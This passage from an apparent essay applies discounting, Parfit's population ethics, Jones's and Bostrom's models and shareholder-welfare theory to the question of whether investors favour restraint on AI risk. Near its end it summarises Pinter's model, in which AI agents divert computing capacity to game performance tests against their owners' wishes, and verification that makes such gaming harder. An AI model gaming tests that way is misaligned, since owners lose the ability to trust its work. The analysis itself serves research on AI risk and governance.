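Discounting wellbeing is harder to justify. The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that giving less weight to later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Economists now use a formula named after him, in which the discount rate for money is:

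r = ρ + γ × g

Here ρ is pure time preference, which gives people's wellbeing less weight merely because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Somebody who follows Ramsey sets ρ at zero. If γ is 2 and consumption grows by 2% a year, they would still discount money at 4%, because people in the future will be richer and a dollar will do less for them. But if a catastrophe made people 1% poorer every year, the same formula would give a rate of −2%, and a loss of $100 a century from now should count as about $750 today.

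In *Discounting the Future* (1994), the philosopher John Broome explained how economists and philosophers can both be right about discounting. Economists are usually discounting goods, which the market prices, while philosophers object to discounting people's wellbeing. The mistake is to apply a market discount rate to deaths. Parfit pointed out that at 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He thought that distance in time mattered no more in itself than distance in space.

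Kenneth Arrow, another economist, defended a positive ρ. So many people may live after us that, if they counted equally with us, we might have to invest nearly everything we have for their benefit. Arrow thought morality lets a generation favour itself to some extent. That seems reasonable when we decide how much to save for future people, but it is a weaker defence of endangering them, for the reason Parfit gave about strangers.

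Future wellbeing can be discounted without favouring anyone, because the people in question may never live. The British government's Stern Review of climate change (2006) set ρ at only 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance of extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of extinction risk, builds on an older result that a person's own mortality is enough to make them discount the future at a constant rate. Extinction risk has the same effect, so, in the words of the study's subtitle, "Acknowledging Extinction Risk Reduces the Incentive to Prevent It". Somebody who faces a 1% chance of death each year has about a 61% chance of being alive in fifty years. If extinction risk raises the total to 3% a year, that chance falls to 22%, and a safeguard that would only start to help in fifty years is worth much less to them.

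### Alice, Bob and the pension scheme

The supporter of universal ownership who made the rough calculation for AI noticed a similar problem among living savers. Alice is 27, Bob is 63, and they belong to the same pension scheme. If the scheme accepts a loss now for higher profits over the coming decades, both pay, but Alice gets most of the benefit.

The proposed fix is for each scheme to set an "appetite" for unequal treatment of the generations. With an appetite of 50%, a measure's benefit must be at least twice its short-term cost. The pension fund that stood to gain $600 million from a delay costing $400 million should no longer support it, because the benefit would have to be at least $800 million. In the rough AI calculation, the same adjustment would halve the acceptable loss on AI holdings, from 25% to 12.5%.

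The adjustment makes restraint harder to justify. It protects Bob from paying for Alice's future and does nothing for people born after both have died. Trustees could favour the young by setting the appetite above 100%, but would then approve measures that cost the fund more than they brought in.

The adjustment isn't based on self-interest either. It is in Bob's interest to refuse any measure that pays off after his death, and in Alice's to accept any that pays off well enough during her life. Neither interest yields a figure of 50%. The trustees' reason is moral, because they have to decide what is fair between two people to whom they owe a duty.

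The proposal includes two ways to avoid the choice. Trustees could count only the dangers that might strike now, since those threaten Bob too. Or share prices might rise as soon as the danger falls, so that Bob could sell at a profit. Either would keep the argument based on self-interest, but the proposal's author is confident that markets won't start pricing such risks accurately within about three years.

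The author also suggests that the scheme already benefits Bob at Alice's expense, because it owns companies that grow now and leave younger people with the damage. Restraint would then undo an injustice. This argument is the most persuasive part of the proposal, and it doesn't depend on Alice belonging to the scheme. If it is unjust for Bob to profit from endangering her later life, it is just as unjust for him to profit from endangering a 27-year-old with no pension, or a child who isn't born yet.

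### The most an investor can lose

An investor can lose no more than the whole portfolio. If a government seized every share and bond that a $100 billion fund owns, but nobody died, the fund would lose $100 billion. It would lose the same amount if an AI system killed everyone on Earth.

A safeguard that made the seizure two percentage points less likely would be worth $2 billion to the fund, and one that made extinction one point less likely would be worth $1 billion. Under the portfolio test, the fund should therefore pay twice as much for the first safeguard.

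Even that may overstate an investor's financial loss from extinction. People want money to spend it. A retired teacher whose pension the government has seized still has rent to pay, whereas nobody needs a pension after extinction. A contract that pays a million dollars if everyone dies is worthless. So an investor who cared only about having enough money whenever she needed it might fear expropriation but be indifferent to extinction. Hardly anyone is like this, which suggests that people who fear extinction aren't mainly afraid for their savings.

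A defender of the portfolio argument could reply that losing everything is bad enough to make investors prevent it, even without a finer scale of losses. This works when restraint is cheap or lowers the risk a lot, but otherwise the limit on what investors can lose matters. Suppose that all the world's investors together own $100 trillion. With 8 billion people alive, valuing extinction at $100 trillion means valuing each life at $12,500. A safeguard that lowered the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would save 80,000 lives on average, yet by this test investors should refuse to pay more than $1 billion for it.

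The test also sets no matching limit on gains. If an AI boom would double a portfolio's value, an investor who cares only about expected value should accept up to a 50% chance of losing it all.

### Extinction and a disaster with survivors

Parfit asked his readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite.

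If we count only deaths among today's 8 billion people, most people are right. The first war kills 7.92 billion, and the second kills 80 million more. But the survivors of the first war could have children and eventually rebuild, while the second ends human history. Parfit noted that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and that the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. If humanity lasted just one million more years, at the present rate of about 130 million births a year, another 130 trillion people would be born.

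An investor would lose about as much money in a war that killed 99% of people as in one that killed everyone. The first war would presumably wipe out every stock market, so the deaths of the remaining 80 million people would not reduce the portfolio's value any further.

Many philosophers reject Parfit's view because they don't think we have a duty to bring people into existence. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On this view, a couple who decide not to have a child deprive nobody, because no child exists to miss out. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns similarly argued in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) that causing extinction is wrong because of the early death, pain and despair it brings to people who exist, not because future people never get to live.

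Parfit and Narveson would disagree sharply about a world in which everyone freely chose to have no children, but much less about a firm that risked killing everyone alive. Even on Narveson's view, Parfit's second war is worse than the first by 80 million deaths, about as many as in the Second World War. So thinking that Parfit gives too much weight to future people is no reason to adopt the portfolio test, which also ignores most of the loss to the living.

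Living people may have a further stake in humanity's survival. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how you would feel if you knew that you would live a normal life but that everyone else would die thirty days after you. He expects most of us would be horrified and lose interest in projects such as cancer research. If he is right, much of what people value in their own lives depends on others living after them, and investors' financial returns don't account for that.

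### Wronging people who don't exist yet

We can doubt that anyone has a duty to create future people and still think that a firm can wrong those who will exist. Parfit gives the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. He harmed the child even though she hadn't been born when he left the glass there.

Larger decisions raise what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Each of us exists only because our parents conceived us when they did. A widely used AI model changes where people work and whom they meet, so after a few generations its release affects who is alive. Suppose Aster releases a model that slowly poisons a region, and a girl born there in 2150 is often ill but has a life worth living. If Aster hadn't released the model, her parents would never have met. She is no worse off than she would otherwise have been, so it seems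 Aster hasn't harmed her.

Aster may still have wronged the girl, as the lodger wronged his landlady by reading her letters. She may have a claim that firms take account of whoever will live in the region, and Aster ignored it. Rahul Kumar defended a view like this in *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003). Parfit thought we can object to such choices without finding a victim. On his view, it is worse if the people who live in 2150 are ill than if different, healthy people live instead, and that gives Aster a reason to hold back even if it owes this to nobody in particular.

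After extinction, no such girl would exist, and nobody would be left to complain. The only people the firm had wronged would be those alive at the time, and it would have killed them all.

### Investors as people who can die

A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill investors too. For a saver with a $200,000 pension, a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $2,000. When US government agencies assess safety rules, they value an average American's life at about $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000. By that measure, a 1% risk to her life matters fifty times as much as a 1% risk to her pension.

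In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates how much safety spending this interest in survival would justify. He assumes that people will develop advanced AI, and his baseline assumes a 1% chance that it causes extinction at the end of a decade. Safety spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The people in the model care only about their own consumption and survival, and give no weight to future generations.

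The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies:

s/(1 − s) = (responsiveness of the risk to spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life)

Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is measured in years of average consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth. With a deliberately low responsiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. In the full baseline, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

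Jones admits that the inputs are very uncertain, so he ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of income. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. Including even one future generation as large as the present population raised the baseline amount from 15.8% to 29.5%.

People who doubt that we owe anything to the unborn can therefore still support very large spending on safety. But the self-interest in this model is that of everyone combined. Suppose that a safeguard costs $80 billion and lowers everyone's chance of death by a hundredth of a percentage point. That reduction is worth $1,000 to somebody who values her life at $10 million, and it would cost each person $10 if all 8 billion people split the bill equally. No single person or fund would gain enough to justify paying the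 $80 billion alone. People who own no shares have as much reason to want to live as people who do, so the result supports restraint without grounding it in investors' interest.

### How much risk would they accept for growth?

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. His simplest model assumes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. In this model, it is best to keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. For an average American today, a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption.

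The answer then depends on γ, the curvature of utility. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should use the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, so total wellbeing can never rise above a fixed limit. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't use the AI at all, whatever γ is, because 10% growth divided by 2% risk is 5, and life is already worth more than that.

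A second model treats the risk as a single gamble at the start. It gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in return for different benefits:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Jones explains that longer life and the risk of death come "in the same units", so the gain from longer life doesn't shrink as people get richer.

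Discounting the future less pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but can push it above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too. In the model, however, the alternative to using AI now is never using it. If people could have the same longer lives after a delay, they would lose far less by waiting. Jones notes that delay may be best while the risk is still falling.

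He also points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse. So counting investors as people who can die raises the value of their survival, but it doesn't capture what Parfit thought was distinctive about losing everyone.

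### Bostrom on existing people

Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people to give great weight to future generations. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets future generations aside and asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without a great advance in medicine.

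He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

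Waiting can make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's formula implies that existing people should wait only until the risk has fallen to about 19%. After that, they would lose more expected years of life to another year of ordinary deaths than another year of research would save. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait would be a little over nine years.

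Discounting makes people more cautious in this basic model because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. If life after superintelligence would also be much better, discounting can have the opposite effect, since impatient people want the better life sooner. In more detailed versions, Bostrom often finds that the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully.

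Binder (2021) had already found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish people who value their own survival should take even bigger risks than humanity as a whole should. Someone with 40 years left has little to lose compared with a species that might last for millions of years. Jones's spending result doesn't contradict this, because safety research lowers the risk without giving up AI's benefits, while delay postpones them. People's interest in their own survival therefore supports paying for safeguards more strongly than it supports delay. An old or ill investor may even have good reason to oppose delay.

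Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Suppose a firm could, with certainty, give 3% of humanity 1,400 years of life each by killing the other 97%. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so his calculation favours the deal, though almost anyone would call it mass murder. A gamble that everyone shares is fairer than a plan to sacrifice most people for the rest, but comparing averages doesn't capture that difference.

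Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and he leaves future generations for later work. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he defended the focus on existing people as perhaps one component of a more plausible and complex moral view. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this too convenient. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if a catastrophe might come before the rest of the work. He also objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000.

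Bostrom takes into account that people care about each other. An old woman might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that this covers only concern for people who are already alive. He also cares about future generations, who can't return the concern.

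## Shareholders who care about other people

An investor can share Häggström's concern for people who will never return it. A pensioner with an index fund may give to famine relief, drive an electric car and fear an AI catastrophe on the other side of the world, even if her pension would survive it. If shareholders want more than money, a firm that serves them may have to restrain itself even when doing so makes them poorer.

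### When charity isn't enough

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) accept Friedman's view that executives should run a company as its owners wish, but they deny that the owners wish only for money. They ask why a consumer who would spend $100 of her own to prevent $120 worth of pollution wouldn't want a company she partly owns to do the same.

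Friedman would have told the company to make profits, pay them out and let shareholders support whatever causes they like. Hart and Zingales agree with him about corporate charity, because a shareholder can give a dollar to a hospital as easily as the company can, and she can choose which hospital. They disagree with him when a company can prevent a harm more cheaply than its shareholders could undo it. Their example is Walmart, which sold high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders could have spent their dividends on gun control campaigns, but Walmart could simply have stopped selling the magazines.

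AI firms face both kinds of choice. If Aster gives $10 million to a university for safety research, its shareholders could have made the same gift themselves, so Friedman has a point. But if Aster releases a dangerous model, its shareholders can't use their dividends to undo the release.

### How the vote works

Hart and Zingales want shareholders to vote on such questions. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models these votes, using pollution as the example. In the model, if most shareholders care even slightly about other people, the majority will choose whatever is best for society as a whole.

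In the model, a firm can do harm worth h to people outside it, or pay d to avoid the harm. Avoiding it is worthwhile for society when h is greater than d. There are r investors, who own equal parts of every firm, so each bears d/r of the cost. Each gives her own money full weight and gives the net effect on everyone else a weight of λ, which lies between 0 and 1. "Everyone else" includes the other shareholders, who lose money too. She votes as if her vote will decide the matter, since it makes no difference otherwise. She therefore votes to avoid the harm when:

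λ × [h − (1 − 1/r) × d] > d/r

Suppose that restraint would cost an AI firm $1 billion and benefit people outside it by $1.5 billion, and that the firm has 10 million equal shareholders. Each shareholder would lose $100. The others would lose $999,999,900 between them, so everyone but her would gain a net $500,000,100. If she values a dollar to other people at λ times a dollar to herself, she should vote for restraint when λ × $500,000,100 is more than $100. That is true for any λ above about 0.0000002, which means she would give up $1 to bring other people a little over $5 million.

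As the number of shareholders grows, each one's own loss shrinks towards zero, while the net gain to others stays at about $500 million. In the limit, any positive λ is enough for them to support restraint. The same shareholders would reject restraint that brought outsiders only $800 million, because it would cost the other owners more than that.

The benefit can be uncertain. Slides from a talk by Hart (2021) give the formula as a person's satisfaction from her own consumption plus λ times the *expected* net impact of her decision on others. If restraint lowered the probability of a $150 billion disaster by one percentage point, the expected benefit would be the $1.5 billion in the example.

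Large owners would have to care much more about other people to vote for restraint. Someone who owned 20% of the same firm would lose $200 million while others gained a net $700 million, so they would vote for restraint only if their λ were above 0.29. Broccardo and colleagues make a similar comparison for the chemical company DuPont. In 1984, DuPont could have spent $19 million on incinerating a toxic chemical instead of releasing it into the Ohio River, where it did an estimated $350 million of damage. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so incineration would have cost them $3.8 million. An investor today with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 would lose 19 cents in the same situation. The calculation is hypothetical, and the economists have no evidence that the family had any part in DuPont's decision to pollute.

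Selling the shares in protest would achieve less than voting, because less scrupulous investors would buy them. In the model, nobody sells unless some investors care a great deal. With the AI firm's numbers, those investors would need a λ of at least 0.5.

### What the result assumes

This result doesn't depend on the portfolio argument. Broccardo and colleagues don't deny that one firm's harm can reduce other firms' profits, but they leave out such effects to study harm to people who aren't investors. They also assume that the vote is binding and that everyone knows the values of h and d.

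They also assume that each extra dollar lost matters equally to an investor, however many she has already lost. On that assumption, if shareholders voted on restraint at a thousand firms at once, the costs and benefits would both be a thousand times larger, and the same people would vote yes. But someone willing to lose $100 may be unwilling to lose $100,000 of her retirement savings, so even a majority who care about other people might vote for too little restraint.

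The tiny threshold depends most on how λ works. Hart and Zingales assumed in their 2017 paper that a shareholder feels responsible only for her own share of the harm. One ten-millionth of the $1.5 billion benefit is $150, so a shareholder in the AI firm would give up $100 only if λ were above about 0.67, more than three million times the later threshold. The 2022 paper drops this assumption as ad hoc, which is a fair description because Hart and Zingales had introduced it partly to stop concern for society from overwhelming a small shareholder's interest in profit.

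But the earlier version may describe people better. Both papers cite experiments suggesting that people's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the good they can do. Voting records don't settle the matter. Only 3% of environmental and social proposals won a majority in 2016, and 20% did in the first half of 2021. Broccardo and colleagues attribute the low success rates to restrictive voting rules and to fund managers who think they may consider only their clients' returns, but the rates could also be low because shareholders care less about large numbers of strangers than the model assumes. If so, shareholders may not vote for much more restraint when a danger threatens a billion people than when it threatens a million.

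Somebody also has to pay to put a proposal on the ballot. If that costs $1 million, the model implies that only investors with a λ above 0.002 would support a fund that pays for it. That weight is still small, but it is 10,000 times what they need to vote yes.

### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales think that, without a vote, public companies tend to lose whatever social conscience they have. They call this "amoral drift". Suppose a clean company is worth $100 million. If it polluted, it would be worth $150 million but do $60 million of damage. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 million for all the shares and announces that, if he wins control, anyone who refused will have to sell at a price that values the company at $110 million.

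A small shareholder knows that her decision almost certainly won't change the outcome. If the bid fails, she has sold at the $120 million price and can buy her shares back at the $100 million price. If it succeeds, she has avoided the lower price paid to shareholders who refused. So she and everyone else sell, even if most of them would have voted against the pollution, and the bidder makes $30 million.

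Nobody has a similar incentive to clean up a dirty company. A conscientious bidder would have to pay $150 million for a company that would be worth $100 million after he stopped the pollution.

Hart and Zingales acknowledge that American courts and takeover defences have made such bids rare. They think the drift continues anyway, because many directors and fund managers believe, mistakenly in their view, that they have a legal duty to maximise financial value.

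*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company had the scattered public shareholders of Hart and Zingales's model, and both had tried to shield their boards from investors who wanted profit. The chapter argues that the threat came instead from employees and suppliers. Start-ups are short of cash, so they often pay them partly in shares. At an AI company, this creates what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", who stand to make a fortune from its growth and can cripple it by leaving.

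In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit dismissed Altman as chief executive. Many employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor that also supplied OpenAI's computing power. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Three months later, a sale of employees' shares valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

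The chapter's explanation of why the board gave way is admittedly speculative. Employees who were loyal to Altman, or who thought the board was wrong about safety, would have made the same threat as employees who feared for their shares. Under the voting model, greed also explains less than it seems to. An employee who owned 0.01% of the AI firm in the earlier example would lose $100,000 from restraint, but a λ of 0.0002 would be enough for her to support it. Either OpenAI's employees didn't believe that dismissing Altman would make the public much safer, or people care about strangers less consistently than the model assumes.

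The chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets its safety goals. But safety is hard to measure, and a bonus that depends on the next three years won't make anyone careful about a danger decades away. The chapter concludes that citizens who think AI is a serious threat shouldn't rely on companies' private arrangements to deal with it.

### Sympathy as a proxy

A vote for restraint is not self-interested, even by the economists' own account. Broccardo and colleagues describe a doctor deciding whether to be vaccinated early in a pandemic. The vaccine is worth 20 to her and 100 to the people she might otherwise infect, and it costs her 30. If she gives other people's benefit half the weight of her own (λ = 0.5), she values getting vaccinated at 20 − 30 + 50 = 40, so she goes ahead. But they count only 20 − 30 = −10 as her own wellbeing, because counting the full 40 would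 mean the pandemic had made her better off.

Similarly, each shareholder who votes for restraint in the AI example ends up $100 poorer, with no warm feeling to make up for it. The name "shareholder welfare" is therefore slightly misleading, because a company that follows the vote does what its shareholders choose, which in this case leaves them worse off.

Appealing to shareholders' concern for other people improves on the portfolio argument. A farmer in Chad can matter to an index fund's owners even if his death would cost the fund almost nothing. But his interests still count only indirectly, through shareholders' sympathy instead of their wealth.

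People's sympathy often doesn't extend to foreigners. Broccardo and colleagues assume that investors care about everyone the harm affects, but they acknowledge that people are more likely to care about their own community. Suppose that $1.2 billion of the $1.5 billion benefit would go to people abroad, and that shareholders care only about their compatriots, including one another. They would weigh a $300 million benefit against a $1 billion cost, and would vote no however much they cared about people at home.

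Wealthier shareholders also have more votes. In the model, every investor has an equal holding, but in reality a few rich owners can outvote millions of small ones, and a founder with special voting shares, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

The conditionality argument applies here too, because Aster's caring shareholders could sell their shares to people with a λ of zero, who would reject any restraint that cost them money. Owners who hated some group would be worse, since they might welcome harm to it. The economists exclude this possibility by assuming that λ is never negative. That is sensible for a model, but shareholder welfare is supposed to include everything shareholders care about. We would refuse to count their hatred because its targets have a claim not to be harmed, and that claim doesn't come from the shareholders' welfare.

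A shareholder with a λ of 1 cares about every stranger's dollar as much as her own, but she could still vote to endanger people for profit. Suppose releasing a model would earn its owners $2 billion and cause deaths that an economist values at $1.5 billion. She would vote to release it, because the owners gain more than the victims lose. She counts profit from endangering people as a benefit like any other, and gives no weight to the victims' complaint that nobody was entitled to earn money that way.

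### A majority that wants to go faster

Shareholders can also favour a dangerous release for unselfish reasons. Suppose the people who own 60% of Aster believe that its model will speed up medical research, that the danger is negligible, and that more people would die if the release were delayed by a year. They would vote for release even if they lost money by it.

Broccardo and colleagues' result doesn't apply here, because these shareholders disagree with others about the size of h. If they are wrong about the danger, caring more about strangers won't make them vote more safely. The higher their λ, the more they will pay to release the model. If companies should do what their shareholders want, Aster should release it.

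The shareholders' vote doesn't settle whether the release is permissible. If the majority is wrong about the danger, its good intentions may excuse it from blame, but the release still exposes people to a serious risk without adequate justification. If the majority is right, the lives saved may make the release permissible, but it would be just as permissible if timid shareholders had voted against it.

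A defender could reply that somebody has to decide even when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Broccardo and colleagues list some advantages of leaving such decisions to shareholders. Shareholders can judge one firm at a time, whereas a law has to be general, and they can influence firms in other countries. These are good reasons to let shareholders stop a company from doing harm, but weaker reasons to let them approve a risk to other people's lives, since the people at risk have a better claim to a vote than the owners do.

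### Tastes and duties

So far λ has represented a taste that some shareholders have and others lack. But a shareholder may vote for restraint because she thinks her company has no right to endanger strangers, whatever she feels about them. Her vote would then rest on a moral judgment rather than a taste, much as a juror votes to acquit because the evidence is weak, not because he likes acquittals.

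Hart and Zingales's 2017 paper describes a woman who picks up litter she has dropped by accident but walks past someone else's. Both pieces are equally unpleasant for other people, so sympathy alone wouldn't explain the difference. She feels responsible only for the litter she dropped. Hart and Zingales think shareholders feel the same responsibility for an outcome that their own votes decide.

Hart and Zingales also consider shareholders who follow Kant's rule of acting only on principles that they could want everyone to follow. In the takeover example, such a shareholder would ask what would happen if everybody sold. The owners would gain $20 million and cause $60 million of damage, so she would refuse to sell if her λ were above one third. Enough shareholders like her could stop amoral drift. Hart and Zingales point out that if everyone were like this, nobody would shirk at work or sell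 an overpriced used car either. Their Kantian shareholder would still sell if the bid were high enough, which Kant would hardly have accepted.

If shareholders do vote from duty, their votes may protect the public very well. But the ground of restraint is then the public's moral claim, which the shareholders recognise and only convey to the firm by voting. Their vote doesn't create the firm's duty to hold back, and the firm would still have that duty if the motion failed.

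Suppose a rival is about to release the same model, and its release would put the same people in the same danger. A shareholder moved only by sympathy then has no reason to give up $100 to hold back her own company's model. A shareholder who believes that her own company must not endanger those people may still vote to hold back. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do something bad if others would do it anyway, but leave the question open.

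## Whether investors' interests favour restraint in AI

A shareholder who cares only about her own wealth has little reason to hold back her company's model if a rival will soon release the same one. She would give up money and be barely any safer. The portfolio argument works only if restraint lowers the probability of catastrophe enough to outweigh the profit investors forgo. When one investor or firm acts alone, the reduction is often too small, even for a rich saver whose losses are fully included in the argument.

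### Private costs and a shared risk

Suppose that 1,000 pension funds, each worth $100 billion, supply all the money for a new generation of AI models. If they all refused, the probability of a catastrophe that destroys 60% of their wealth would fall by one percentage point, saving each fund an expected $600 million. Each fund would forgo $50 million in profit, so they would all be better off if none of them invested.

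But if one fund refuses on its own, and this lowers the probability by a thousandth of a percentage point, it gains $600,000 and loses $50 million. Each fund therefore does better by investing, whatever the other 999 do. Economists call this a collective-action problem. The lone fund would probably gain even less than $600,000, since another investor would be glad to take its place.

Condon finds that the size of a universal owner's stake makes no difference, assuming the owner can make a company adopt a policy, so that all its shareholders bear the cost in proportion to their stakes. A binding shareholder vote works like this, which makes voting a better tool for restraint than refusing to invest, although a vote at Aster doesn't bind Beacon.

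Suppose a delay at Aster would be worth $600 million to one of these funds if Aster were the only developer. If there is a 90% chance that Beacon releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the delay is worth only $60 million on average. It could even increase the danger if Beacon is more careless and uses the time to win Aster's customers. But Aster's example might persuade Beacon or a government to act, which would make the delay worth more. Nobody can estimate these effects well, whereas the sales lost to the delay are easy to see.

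Kahan and Rock (2023), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, doubt that universal owners will make one company sacrifice profit for the good of a whole portfolio. They argue that competitors may do whatever the company stops doing, that American corporate law focuses on the value of the single firm, and that managers such as BlackRock run portfolios for many clients, some of whom would lose from the sacrifice. Gordon replies that the law already lets boards favour one group of shareholders, such as a controlling family, over another, and that diversified investors already push companies to take risks that suit a portfolio better than a single holding. He thinks the obstacles are practical, chiefly whether shareholders will support the directors. But he accepts the point about competitors. If Exxon pumped less oil, a producer like Aramco could pump more, so a portfolio investor might not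 support the cut unless it was part of a plan to bring about government limits. For AI, the point about competitors matters more than the legal dispute, because a change in corporate law wouldn't stop a rival from going ahead.

Profits from AI also come sooner than most of the feared losses and are easier to estimate. Investors can read a listed company's sales in its accounts, but they have no record of past AI catastrophes, and companies disclose little about the danger. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of the 24 AI risks in their expert survey. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, and almost no company of any kind mentioned the danger of racing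 to deploy AI at the expense of safety. A company may know about risks it doesn't disclose, but outside investors can't easily price them.

A fund manager who takes the danger seriously can lose clients long before anyone knows whether she was right. According to Portfolio.hu's *Kimondta a felügyelet* (2026), several managers complained to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that pension funds had dismissed them for holding too few American technology shares and missing high returns.

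### Pinter's model of a common loss

Better information wouldn't solve the whole problem. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter shows that investors can spend too much on AI even when they understand the danger. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the paper presents his own views.

In his model, each firm owns some computing capacity, A, and hands it to an AI agent. The agent uses part of it for the firm's work and diverts the rest, b, to something the owner doesn't want, such as gaming a performance test. It chooses b to maximise:

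m × (profit from the remaining capacity, A − b) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

Here m is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep after allowing for a possible common loss. ψ is the weight that the agent's objective gives to the test score, and b₀ controls how quickly further diversion stops improving the score. The common loss destroys part of everyone's income, and its probability, q, rises with the total capacity that all agents divert, X:

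q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion. Pinter gives the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of how one firm's agents can damage others.

Market prices restrain the agents to some extent. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining AI work more profitable at the margin, and because the agents' objective includes profit, they divert less effort from useful work than they otherwise would. The risk of a common loss weakens this restraint. It lowers the profit that firms expect to keep but leaves the test score unchanged, so agents divert more effort, which makes the loss even more likely.

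With one set of illustrative parameters, the economy has three equilibria, outcomes where everyone's expectations turn out to be right. Agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, and the formula for q gives a probability of loss of roughly 14%, 83% or 99%, respectively. With the same technology, an economy could therefore be fairly safe or almost certain to suffer the loss, depending on what its agents expect of one another.

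Owners first decide how much capacity to install. Each owner is too small to affect wages or the total risk, so each takes both as given. Pinter compares one owner's return from an extra unit of capacity with society's return when all owners expand together, and finds three gaps between the two.

| Gap | What a single owner leaves out |
|---|---|
| Price | When every firm expands, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable at the margin, and agents divert more |
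| Incentive | More diversion raises the risk of a common loss, so firms expect to keep less profit and agents divert more again |
| Direct risk | The common loss becomes more likely, and it destroys income when it happens |

In his main example, at the level of capacity that owners choose, an extra unit costs 0.200 in utility. That equals its value to the owner who installs it, but its value to society is only 0.141. People would be best off with about 14% less capacity than owners choose. If owners could stop their agents from diverting anything, all three gaps would disappear.

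The owners in this model know the probability of the common loss and take it into account when they value their shares. They lose alongside everybody else, because dividends are a fixed share of output and the common loss takes the same fraction from owners as from workers. An owner who controlled every firm would have a financial reason to cut capacity, but no small owner can bring about that cut. Pinter's result therefore supports the claim that investors as a group can gain from restraint, and explains why they may not exercise it.

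Pinter also lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make gaming harder. If all firms buy more verification and keep the same AI capacity, people aren't necessarily better off, because the extra useful work raises wages, which undoes part of the improvement. But if all firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification, diversion and the risk fall with almost no loss of useful output, and people gain. This result is more useful to an investor group deciding what to ask of AI firms than a general call for more safety spending.

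### When markets invest too little

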